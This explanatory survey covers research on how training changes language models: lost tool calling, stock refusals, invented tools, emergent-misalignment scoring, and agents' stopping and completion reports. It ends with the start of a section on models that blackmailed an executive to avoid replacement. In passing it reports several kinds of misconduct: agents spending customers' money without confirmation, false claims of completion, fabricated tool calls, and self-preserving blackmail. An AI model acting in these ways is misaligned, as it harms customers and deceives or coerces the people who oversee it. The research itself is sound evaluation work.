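### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then trained it with RL on Lean problems alone. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the resulting model on both proofs and BFCL. The proof columns in this table give the percentage of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

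| Version | Proofs, miniF2F | Proofs, ProofNet | BFCL, single-turn synthetic calls | BFCL, declining when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 14.3 | 13.4 | 89.4 | 80.0 |
| After SFT on formal mathematics | 84.0 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 95.8 |
| After further RL | 87.7 | 22.6 | 18.1 | 91.3 |
| SFT version plus 100 tool-use traces | 82.0 | 25.8 | 83.8 | 21.7 |
| SFT version plus 18,000 tool-use traces | 85.3 | 28.0 | 80.2 | 49.2 |

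Anyone choosing between Qwen3-32B and the specialised versions based only on their proofs would have picked a model that could barely call a tool. Its score for declining to call tools improved, because a model that hardly ever calls a tool passes nearly every test in which the correct response is not to call one.

To restore tool use, the researchers needed examples that combined searches with correct Lean proofs, which neither Qwen3-32B nor Goedel-Prover could produce alone. Qwen3-32B could search, but fewer than 1% of its proofs passed Lean's checks. So the researchers had Qwen3-32B search Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems, and gave the results to Goedel-Prover, which wrote the proof. About 21% of these proofs passed. The researchers kept those that used at least one theorem from the search, leaving 18,000 traces, and selected 100, favouring traces with varied searches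 and several useful results.

Training on these 100 traces raised the SFT version's BFCL score from 4.6% to 83.8% and the number of ProofNet problems it solved from 40 to 48 out of 186. Of the 48 proofs, 36 used a theorem that the specialised model had never produced without the search tool. Losing tool use had therefore also limited the model at the task its developers cared about.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training had suppressed tool use without erasing it. Their traces involved only one search tool, yet the model could then call tools for weather, databases and files. Using 18,000 traces instead of 100 did not raise the BFCL score further, although one would expect it to if the model were learning the skill from scratch.

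The recovery took more training than the figure of 100 traces suggests. The researchers repeated those traces 128 times to roughly match the amount of training in a single pass through the 18,000. The result therefore shows that a few different examples are enough when repeated many times, but not that a small amount of training is enough. The researchers also stress that BFCL uses a different format from the Lean traces. In their sample trace, however, each tool call is a JSON object, a common way of writing structured data, inside the tags that Qwen models normally use. The traces may therefore have restored a familiar format as well as a general skill.

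Despite these reservations, suppression is the more plausible explanation, since 100 theorem searches contain little information about other tools. A capable model might still learn tool calling quickly from scratch. The researchers could test this by using the same traces to train a similar model that had never learned to call tools.

They had first tried to recover the skill by merging the specialised model with Qwen3-32B using spherical interpolation, which moves the weights along an arc between the two models. They tried mixtures in steps of 10%. As Qwen3-32B's share grew, the merged model regained its ability to call tools but wrote worse proofs, and no mixture kept both skills at full strength. This kind of merge dilutes the changes that improved the proofs along with those that harmed tool use.

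Unlike the matched comparison of single-turn and multi-turn data, this study can't isolate the effect of one-shot training. The mathematics examples were all one-shot, they covered a narrow subject, and there were a very large number of them. Any of these three factors could have caused the loss. To separate the factors, researchers would have to train Qwen3-32B on an equally large set of single exchanges about many subjects, and on much smaller sets of proofs.

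### One-shot examples that improved revision

An experiment on trading software shows that training on single exchanges doesn't have to weaken later steps. In *QuantCode Model*, Chernysh, Ekhtibarov and Zmitrovich (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to turn descriptions of trading strategies into programs. They first continued its pretraining on 5 to 6 billion tokens of code from trading projects, then fine-tuned it on about 800 requests, each paired with one complete, working program. In the test, the model had up to ten attempts and received feedback after each failure.

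| Stage | Success on the first attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| After training on trading code | 32.3% | 32.5% |
| After fine-tuning on requests and programs | 58.3% | 79.5% |

After training on raw code, the model wrote better first attempts but almost never corrected a failed one. Its score rose 10 points on first attempts but fell 15 points over ten attempts, so a test of first attempts alone would have shown only the gain. Chernysh and colleagues suspect that training on raw code, which contained no conversations, weakened the model's ability to follow instructions and use feedback.

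The 800 fine-tuning examples were one-shot, with no failed attempts or revisions. The fine-tuned model still corrected about half of its failed first attempts, while the original model corrected a third. The one-shot format evidently didn't prevent the model from learning to use feedback better, or from recovering that ability.

The training on raw code also damaged the model's tool calls, which often lacked a closing tag, and the fine-tuning did not repair them. The trading benchmark extracts programs from ordinary text, so it could not detect this problem. The researchers noticed it only when they prepared the model for use in a software development tool. Merging the model with the original did not fix the tool calls either.

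After training on complete trajectories from a larger model, the merged model produced valid calls again but solved only 16.3% of software-repair tasks, compared with 23.7% for the original model. This is a reason for caution about Goedel-Prover's recovery, because its BFCL scores cover only single-turn calls and don't show whether it also regained the ability to complete long tasks with unfamiliar tools.

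### Tools that almost fit

Training on multi-step tool use can also damage skills that its developers don't measure. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 6,000 trajectories from a simulated office and 15,000 from public collections. The first fine-tuned version completed at least 99% of new office tasks, up from about half before fine-tuning. But its score on BFCL's single-turn synthetic calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%.

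This version made no tool call on 374 of 400 simple requests. In 255 of these, it wrote that it had no access to the tool it had just received. The researchers traced the problem to the public data, in which about 780 of the trajectories contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools". The problem did not show up in the office tests, because it was clear whether each task needed a tool.

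Kovalenko and Redchych removed 1,751 trajectories with such refusals, limited the number of other examples that opened without a tool call, and trained a new version, which brought the BFCL score back to 84.8%. Across all the single-turn categories, the new version correctly answered 157 prompts that the original model had got wrong, but failed 272 that the original had got right. On BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, success rose from 26.0% to 35.5%, because the office training had taught the model to carry information from step to step.

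About half of the 272 losses were on prompts where the model should not have called any of the tools offered. It tended to call the tool closest in topic. For example, it used a tool for internal rates of return when asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. The airline's agent could make the same mistake if a customer asked for a refund and the only available tool changed bookings.

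After the clean-up, every public trajectory in the training data contained a tool call. The office data included requests that needed no tool, but none where a tool looked suitable and was not, so every training request that matched a tool's topic led to a call. The original model often correctly declined to call a tool that only looked suitable, but the new training removed this tendency.

The researchers first tried to remedy this by adding office tasks with the necessary tool removed. The model's rate of correct declines on BFCL's synthetic requests stayed at 75.0%, well below the original 88.8%. The model had learned to decline when a tool was missing, but this did not teach it to decline when a similar tool was present.

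For the second attempt, they took requests from the public data and replaced the correct tools with others on the same topic. They kept only the cases that the original model declined, used its answers as training targets, and added 1,500 of these examples to the mix. The rate of correct declines rose to 89.6%, and the model's average over BFCL's main groups exceeded the original model's for the first time (70.0 compared with 68.7).

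In a separate test, the models worked in a simulated online shop with tools they had never seen. The researchers counted how often each model paid, cancelled or refunded without first asking the customer to confirm. Over 547 tasks, the original model did this 7 times, the version trained without near-miss examples 24 times, and the version trained with them 64 times. Success at refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the near-miss examples made the model better at choosing between calling a tool and declining, but worse at the intermediate step of asking for confirmation.

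BFCL doesn't check whether an agent asks before it spends a customer's money, so on BFCL alone, the version with the most unconfirmed actions would have looked like the best one. Fine-tuning also increased unconfirmed actions in the shop for the other three small models. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run each, and none involves a model with more than 4 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger agents.

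RL can similarly weaken a model's restraint in calling tools. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL to reason before calling tools. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two tests of instruction following barely changed. But when a request needed a tool and none was available, the model invented one in 90.2% of responses, up from 34.8% before the training.

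RL without the reasoning step raised this share only to 41.4%. Yin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main cause, but the version without it also learned less of the intended task, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning the task. RL on school maths, which involved no tools, also increased invented calls. Switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B, a newer model, raised the share only from 4.1% to 5.4%, so reasoning doesn't always have such a large effect.

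Training the reasoning model to prefer honest answers reduced invented calls from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its reward on the original tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Simply instructing the model not to use unavailable tools reduced invented calls only to 87.5%.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's written reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B stopped producing valid reasoning after training on maths or code examples whose reasoning sections were empty. The loss was often greatest in the subject of the training data. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model trained to imitate short agent trajectories with many actions and little reasoning. In a physics example, the model rambled for nearly 38,000 characters before guessing wrongly, while a differently trained version reached the right answer in about 10,700.

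### Scoring many behaviours at once

A single score can hide changes in behaviour even when it is meant to measure behaviour broadly. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. To test for it, researchers commonly ask the model eight open-ended questions and report the percentage of answers that a judge model labels as misaligned.

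Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared this percentage with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) and hallucination. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and used 3,202 test items, leaving out those that matched the subject of the fine-tuning. For behaviour $b$, they measured the shift

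$$\Delta_b=\frac{r_b(M')-r_b(M)}{1-r_b(M)}$$

where $r_b(M)$ is the rate of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning and $r_b(M')$ is the rate afterwards. The denominator is the amount by which the rate could still rise. If a model's deception rate goes from 60% to 72%, for example, the shift is $0.12/0.40=0.30$.

Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the standard eight-question test but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Fine-tuning on misaligned maths answers also produced a score of 0.00, but a shift of 0.31 in deception. Because the models already had deception rates between 46% and 70%, that shift means a rise of only about 9 to 17 percentage points, which is still far from zero.

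The standard test tracked the overall amount of change well (its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84), but it was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the test. In 68% of these pairs, the models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. A developer could reasonably use the single score to look for severe misalignment, but not to rule out a change in deception.

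The study trained each combination of model and dataset only once and used judge models to score the responses. For deception and discrimination, the judges compared responses with reference answers, so a model that had only become less capable could look misaligned. Separate capability tests suggest that this does not explain the main results. The benchmark does not yet include multi-turn conversations.

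*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured many more behaviours, but for a different kind of intervention. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activations while it generates text, which can make it more concise, for instance. The researchers steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the effect on all 67 behaviours in their list.

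The results form a matrix whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the average change in behaviour $j$ as steering towards behaviour $i$ gets stronger. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, whereas random steering directions changed scores by about 0.007.

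For some pairs of behaviours, the sign of the effect depended on which one the researchers steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this.

A single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. If fine-tuning has a similar structure, a few well-chosen tests could detect much of the change it causes. But about half of the significant effects remained largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern. Steering also differs too much from training for these percentages to be used as estimates of what fine-tuning does.

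### What a fixed list leaves out

Someone has to think of each item on a list of behaviours in advance. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two models' free text and looking for differences they did not expect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their program gives the same prompts to a model before and after a change, and a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and describes how they differ. A second language model uses this description to judge new responses without being told which model wrote them. The program keeps a description only if it passes a statistical test that also allows for the large number of descriptions tried.

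To check the method, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The program identified the persona in every run, even though its prompts were about other subjects. Instructed personas may be easier to detect than the subtle effects of training. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 descriptions passed the test on one set of prompts.

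Comparing models' outputs doesn't require a list of behaviours to check, but it does require prompts that bring out the differences. If none of the prompts offers a tool, the comparison can't show that a model has stopped calling tools. *AuditBench* (2026), which builds models with hidden behaviours for researchers to find, used both standard tests and output comparisons. Its retrained models kept 95.4% of their original performance on standard tests of instruction following, but comparing their outputs revealed invented facts, irrelevant tangents and occasional inappropriate content. Its researchers caution that these checks can't rule out subtler changes.

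A benchmark can mismeasure even an ability it lists if it expects a different format from the one the model uses. Kovalenko and Redchych found that BFCL's software could not recognise a tool call in any answer from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that often wrote its calls as ordinary code. The model therefore scored 0% on single-turn synthetic calls and 100% on declining when no tool fitted. With software that also accepted other formats, the scores were 24.7% and 87.5%.

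## Experiments on whether agents stop at the right time

A test that scores only the final result can't show whether an agent stopped for a good reason. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied the decision to stop in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* by giving agents a search tool that stopped working. The agents almost always recognised its results as useless, yet most kept searching until they ran out of actions. Other experiments have found the opposite error, agents declaring a task finished too early.

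### Why the final score is not enough

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes premature termination, in which an agent stops before the task is done, from two ways of going on too long. In missed termination, the agent keeps acting after the task is complete, for instance by checking the traveller's booking again after the confirmation arrives. In a step loop, it repeats earlier steps, such as a fruitless search, without a good reason, which can happen before the task is finished.

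Suppose three agents have a broken search tool and can take at most eight actions. The first always answers on its sixth action, the second waits until its last action, and the third answers after five useless results in a row. All three answer from memory, so their scores may be identical.

The differences appear only when conditions change. If the limit rises to sixteen actions, the agent that waits for the last action makes about twice as many searches but gathers no more evidence. If the tool recovers after four failures, the agent that counts useless results continues to use it, while the agent that always stops at its sixth action gets only one good result.

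### A search tool made to fail

Zhang, Wan and colleagues used questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer requires facts from two Wikipedia articles. Every question had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent could search, look up a keyword in the current article or submit an answer. It could take at most eight actions.

The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions' knowledge bases. They tested six versions of the tool: one always worked, one always failed, three recovered after one, two and three failures respectively, and one failed from the third result onwards. An agent that always gave up quickly would do badly with the versions that recover, and an agent that never gave up would do badly with the version that always fails.

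The researchers recorded the agents' judgments separately from their actions. After each result, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the agent whether the result was useful or useless. The question and the one-word reply never entered the original conversation, so they could not influence the run.

Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognized useful results, calling a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first found one. Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

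These judgments rarely led the agents to stop. With the tool that always failed, Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions, but then answered only one of them. The larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284. In one run, Haiku called every result irrelevant, recalled a relevant fact at the sixth step and still searched until it had no actions left. When the harness forced Haiku to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of the 284 questions.

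It was also wrong on the other 170. The test gives no credit for telling the user that the search has failed, which would often be the best response in a real product. Reluctance to answer without evidence is also generally good. But the extra searches produced no evidence, and the agent ultimately submitted nothing.

The agents might have continued because they expected the tool to recover. To check this, the researchers asked three smaller models to estimate their chances of success from continuing and from answering at once. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering at once at 595 points, but it did so at only 32 of them. Answering at once would also have been more accurate. After five useless results, an immediate answer from these models was right 15–17% of the time, while the choices they made led to a right answer at most 7% of the time. This comparison applies only to tools that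 do not recover after five failures.

### Measuring what a stop depends on

Useless results accumulate as an agent works, so an agent that stops late can appear to be stopping because of them. The first measure compared how often an agent answered after four or five failures with how often it answered after one or two. A simulated agent that always stopped at its sixth action scored +0.50 on this measure, although it ignored the results.

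A better measure compares decisions at the same step. After $t$ results, let $p_t^{\text{all}}$ be the share of runs in which the agent answers next, among those where it judged every result useless. Let $p_t^{\text{mixed}}$ be the same share among runs where it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Then

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=3}^{6}w_t\big(p_t^{\text{all}}-p_t^{\text{mixed}}\big)$$

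The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger for steps with many runs of both kinds. The sum leaves out the final action, when every agent has a reason to answer.

Suppose that after five results, an agent answers in 60 of 100 runs with only useless results and in 10 of 100 mixed runs. The difference is $0.60-0.10=+0.50$, so the agent is more likely to stop when every result has been useless. An agent that decides when to stop only by the number of results might answer in 30 of 100 runs of each kind, a difference of zero. If an agent answers in 5 of the useless-only runs and 25 of the mixed runs, the difference is −0.20. This agent stops more often when it has already found something useful, which can be sensible.

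Even an agent that always stops after exactly five useless results scores well below 1, because three or four useless results don't change its behavior. In simulation, such an agent scored +0.38.

Without help, all four open models scored below zero, between −0.11 and −0.02. Because a negative score does not always indicate a fault, the researchers also estimated the effect of each additional useless result in a row separately from the effect of earlier useful ones. In the three smaller models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

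The researchers chose Δ after seeing some of their results, which could have biased the choice. They therefore wrote down nineteen predictions and tested them on 300 new questions. All nineteen held, and this time Qwen3-8B answered none of the 289 questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

### Four ways to make an agent stop

To test whether the agents kept searching because they lacked some piece of information, the researchers told them that they could answer from memory, how many actions they had, or when to stop. In another condition, the harness enforced the stopping rule by removing the search tools after five results in a row that the agent had judged useless, leaving only the option to answer. In this table, success is the average over the six versions of the tool.

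| Condition | Qwen3-8B: Δ | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3-32B: Δ | Qwen3-32B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | −0.06 | 44.8% | −0.07 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 | 42.3% | +0.01 | 51.7% |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.20 | 46.4% | 0.00 | 58.1% |
| Permission and the rule in words | −0.18 | 43.9% | +0.08 | 52.6% |
| Enforced rule | +0.33 | 47.4% | +0.33 | 57.2% |
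| Enforced rule and a stated budget | +0.20 | 47.8% | +0.19 | 57.8% |

Permission made Qwen3-8B stop too readily. On 55% of questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before it had received any real result. Permission had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The stated budget included a countdown and a warning that an unanswered question would count as wrong. It raised success for all four models, but the three smaller ones mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the budget was sixteen actions instead of eight, they typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, and they made roughly twice as many tool calls to the failing source without any gain in success. Under the enforced rule, Qwen3-8B typically answered at its sixth action with either budget. Its success was almost the same in the two conditions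 (46.4% and 47.4%), so the score alone would not have shown the difference in when it answered.

When the researchers wrote the rule into the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it (Δ = +0.09 and +0.08), but the other two models did not. The three smaller models might have lost count, so the researchers also displayed each judgment and the running total at every step. Δ remained negative, between −0.14 and −0.24.

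The enforced rule has a positive Δ by design, so its effect on success is more informative. It raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen2.5-7B gained more from the stated budget than from the enforced rule, because its main fault was answering too early.

The harness may not need the agent's judgments, since a simple program that labeled a result useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well. But the threshold has to be chosen carefully. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule ended the attempts just too soon, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41.0% to 19.7%.

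For Claude Haiku 4.5, a sentence in the prompt worked better than the enforced rule. The researchers told the model its budget, that each search would deduct 0.05 points, and that a correct answer would add 1. Its average success rose to 66.3%, from 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. The comparison somewhat favoured the prompt condition, which handled badly formatted replies better. The model answered almost every question, but when it stopped still hardly depended on the evidence.

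This prompt also allowed answers from memory. Some of Haiku's endless searching may therefore have come from an assumption that it needed evidence, rather than an inability to stop.

### Larger models and a model trained to search

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. The researchers had not saved most of its individual judgments, so they could not calculate Δ. Instead, they compared runs in which the tool had failed from the start with runs in which it had failed from the third result, again at the same step. Sonnet 5 answered 12 percentage points more often when the tool had failed from the start. Yet the unaided model still used up its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had to intervene, compared with 282 of 284 for Haiku. With the tool that always failed, enforcing the rule raised Sonnet 5's success from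 40% to 51%.

Reasoning before each action replaced stopping too late with stopping too early. When the tool always failed, Qwen3-32B answered 11% of questions with its thinking mode off and 97% with it on. But when the tool was set to recover after two failures, the thinking model answered 47% of questions before it received any real result.

Search-R1 is a more direct test of whether one-shot training causes the problem, because its developers trained it with RL on multi-step searches, including searches for HotpotQA questions. When the tool always failed, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. At the same step, it was no more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one (the difference was −0.03). It also judged results poorly, calling 89% of them useless when the tool worked, so failing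 to act on its judgments may not be its only problem.

An outcome reward may explain why this training did not help. If the reward does not penalize searches, an agent that uses all its searches gets the same reward as one that stops earlier with the same answer, so multi-step training does not encourage stopping early.

The same pattern appeared outside HotpotQA, in a fact-checking task with 292 claims. After five useless results, the three smaller models answered at most 3% of the time, and the enforced rule raised their success by 13 to 20 points. When the failed results were on the right topic but did not contain the answer, the agents recognised them less reliably and still rarely stopped. In all these tests, though, the researchers created the failures. Real tools can also return outdated or partly correct text, which is harder to dismiss.

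### Asking agents how far they have got

Most agent frameworks end the loop based on the model's output, so they rely on that output to indicate whether work remains. Wang and colleagues tested whether twelve deployed models could report this correctly on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. They required the models to end each message to the customer with a label indicating that the agent needed information, was ready to act, had done part of the work or had completed the task. They determined the correct label by replaying the conversation up to that point and inspecting the state of the simulated phone system.

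Four models usually left the label out. Among those that supplied it, several were accurate before they acted and after they finished, but not in between:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

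The last two models often wrapped their messages in JSON, which the researchers' strict program could not read, so the table shows their scores with the wrapper removed. With the strict program, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, even though it was right every time mid-task. A harness that expected plain text would have been unable to use any of its reports.

In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong labels named a stage that comes before any action, and only 10–18% claimed completion too early. Accuracy also fell as the work went on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 30.5% of the time in the first fifth of the mid-task period and 5.1% in the last fifth.

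GPT-6 Astra's errors after completion are easier to defend. Of its 70 errors, 42 came before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved, and 18 came after it had transferred the customer to a human. The benchmark counted these tasks as complete, but waiting for the customer to say that the phone works is careful, and a transferred customer still has a problem. The model's low score after completion therefore partly reflects how the benchmark defines "completed".

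Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate mid-task than after completion, but not in every setting. Opus 5 was right 63.6% of the time after completion on τ²-bench and 98.8% of the time at the end of shorter, scripted tasks. The models ran with different reasoning settings, so the comparison cannot show what changed between generations.

### Wrong reports and wrong stops

A wrong label did not end the loop in these τ²-bench runs, and the agent could still complete the task, as GPT-5.5 did in one case where both of its mid-task labels were wrong. The benchmark's version without a customer is closer to a test of stopping, because the agent ends the run itself by calling a finishing tool. In one run, the agent called this tool when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks in this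 version, and GPT-5.5 on 30. Some of those runs may have failed for reasons other than an early stop.

To control when a report was due, Wang and colleagues also wrote twelve scripted tasks and stopped each one at fixed points. Six of the seven models in the main analysis were 29 to 89 percentage points less reliable at reporting before a task was complete than after. When they failed this time, they mostly left out the label or called a tool when they should have replied. Adding the correct stage to the context barely reduced the gap, so not knowing the stage can't have been the main problem in this test.

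Withdrawing the tool for the remaining step and assigning that step to another system also raised false claims of completion from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses. The user's task was still unfinished, although a model could reasonably have taken "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do itself.

In a final test, the researchers compared rules for ending the loop, using scripted tasks and eight models. When the harness required a stage label and ended the run if one was missing, the agents completed 40.8% of tasks. When it ended the run at a message without a tool call, they completed 53.8%, but 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote to the user when it should have acted. When it checked the state of the task itself and prompted the agent to continue if work remained, they completed 81.1%.

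That last instruction also told the agent to use default values for any missing details. Without that permission, the same harness completed only 40.8% of tasks, no better than the one that required labels.

### Completion only with checkable evidence

A harness can prevent an agent from stopping too early by requiring proof that the task is done. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tests a method called evidence-carrying termination. Before the run, someone specifies what a complete answer must contain and what kind of evidence each part needs. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that links every claim in its answer to recorded tool results and names the calculation that produces the claim.

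An ordinary program then checks the certificate. It confirms that the cited results exist, that the tool calls succeeded and that the results concern the right items and dates. Then it repeats the calculation. If anything is missing or the values differ, the program returns the reasons and the agent has to continue.

The airline's agent might claim that the earliest Wednesday flight from Paris to Lisbon leaves at 07:10. Its certificate would cite the list of flights and name the operation "find the earliest departure". The program would check the route and date, then find the earliest departure time itself. The specification for the whole task would also require a booking confirmation, so an agent that had only found a flight could not finish.

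In the main experiment, agents worked on synthetic data tasks such as lookups, totals and comparisons over time. Half of the runs started with all the necessary evidence, and the other half lacked some evidence that the agent could still obtain. Liu compared the new method with an existing agent system's controller, which accepts many completions by simple rules. Of the 66 runs with missing evidence, none ended with an unsupported answer under the new method, compared with 40 under the existing controller. Across all 132 runs, agents reached a supported answer in 97 with the new method and 92 with the existing controller.

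The absence of unsupported stops is not very surprising, because the program rejects exactly the kind of answer that the experiment counts as an error. This strictness did not reduce the number of completed tasks, which is the more useful result. A language model that read the whole run and judged whether it was complete did worse on both measures, with 18 unsupported stops in 66 runs and 64 supported answers in 132. It also wrongly kept the agent working in 21 of the 66 runs that already had all the evidence.

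The new method used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the old controller and cost about a quarter of a cent more. It also left 35 runs without a supported answer, because blocking an early stop does not enable the agent to finish the task. If the agent never finds the evidence, the harness needs a separate rule for ending the run, such as a limit on useless results.

The method depends on a good specification. Someone can list the requirements for a flight change in advance, but listing them for a request to investigate why sales fell is much harder. A valid certificate shows only that the answer follows from the recorded results, so if the airline's database is wrong, the answer will be wrong too.

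### Training a model to know when it knows enough

Stopping can also be a target of training. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained models to decide when a medical interview contains enough information for a diagnosis. At each step $t$, the model chooses whether to stop, and a separate model then makes the diagnosis $y_t$. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t=\text{stop}\}\,r(x,y_t)\Big]$$

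Here $x$ is the case and $r$ is the reward for the diagnosis. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 at the step where the model stops and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ makes later stops worth less. For example, with $\gamma=0.95$, a 60% chance of a correct diagnosis after five questions is worth $0.95^5\times0.60$, or about 0.46. An 80% chance after eight questions is worth about 0.53, so the three extra questions are worthwhile.

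The researchers generated conversations between a simulated doctor and patient, and measured the chance of a correct diagnosis after every answer. They looked for moments when a single question and answer raised that chance by at least 50%, and treated stopping as the correct decision there. They then replaced the last question and answer with a less informative pair, which left the chance of a correct diagnosis below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".

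The two conversations were equally long and almost identical, so the model could not tell them apart by length. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the conversations, reasons and decisions with supervised fine-tuning.

This model stopped at better moments than the original model and than one trained by ordinary SFT on the same number of examples. It also did better on skin conditions, which were not in its training data. On those cases, the other two models did worse than a rule that ended the interview after a fixed number of questions.

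In three example conversations, the model trained with ordinary SFT became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. It had apparently learned that long conversations tend to be complete. Training on the matched pairs made the chance of stopping jump when the diagnosis became much easier.

The evidence that the written reasons help is weaker. On 102 test conversations, a model trained on the pairs without reasons made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the model trained with them. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model trained without reasons was fitted too closely to familiar cases. In support, they report that a classifier trained on the models' internal activations did better when the model had been trained with reasons, but they tested the classifier on only about 30 conversations.

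The method also worked for maths, where a small model learned to stop reasoning sooner and solved more problems. Neither experiment involved an agent that used tools. In the medical experiment, the model that decided when to stop did not choose the questions. To apply the method to an agent, developers would need to estimate the agent's chance of success at many points in each run. They would also need examples in which a tool fails permanently and similar ones in which it recovers.

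### How much one-shot training explains

The results of Zhang, Wan and colleagues fit the one-shot explanation in one respect. The agents were good at deciding whether a paragraph helps to answer a question, which is itself a single exchange. To stop after five helpful paragraphs, they must combine several judgments and act on the total, which a single exchange never requires. The coverage argument predicts this gap between judging paragraphs and knowing when to stop, because one-shot training does not directly correct a model's behaviour in the later steps of a run.

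But training on long interactions did not reliably teach models when to stop. Search-R1 was trained with multi-step RL and still did not stop in response to the evidence. The medical model with ordinary SFT was trained on conversations of many lengths, each labeled stop or continue, and learned to decide by length. In both cases, the training covered later steps but let the model succeed without judging the evidence properly. One-shot training may be enough to cause poor stopping, but poor stopping also occurs without it.

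The errors went in both directions, so their direction doesn't point to one-shot training either. Most of the agents with the broken search tool stopped too late, while other agents declared unfinished tasks complete. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode alone changed late stops into early ones. Haiku improved greatly after it was given a sentence about costs, which suggests that unclear instructions also contribute to the errors.

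Tests of deployed models cannot separate these causes, because the models differ in training, size and settings. Researchers could train separate copies of one small model on single exchanges, on ordinary trajectories, and on matched pairs of runs with broken and recovering tools, then measure Δ for each. If one-shot training is the main cause, training on ordinary trajectories should be enough to make Δ clearly positive. Search-R1's result is a reason to doubt that it would be enough.

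## Whether good conduct learned in chat carries over to tool use

An agent can call every tool correctly and still do harm. Until recently, developers mostly used chat examples to train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests. When Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email in 2025, many of them blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's later experiments suggest that chat training can greatly improve conduct with tools, but the effect depends heavily on whether the examples explain why an action is right.

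### Blackmail in a fictional company

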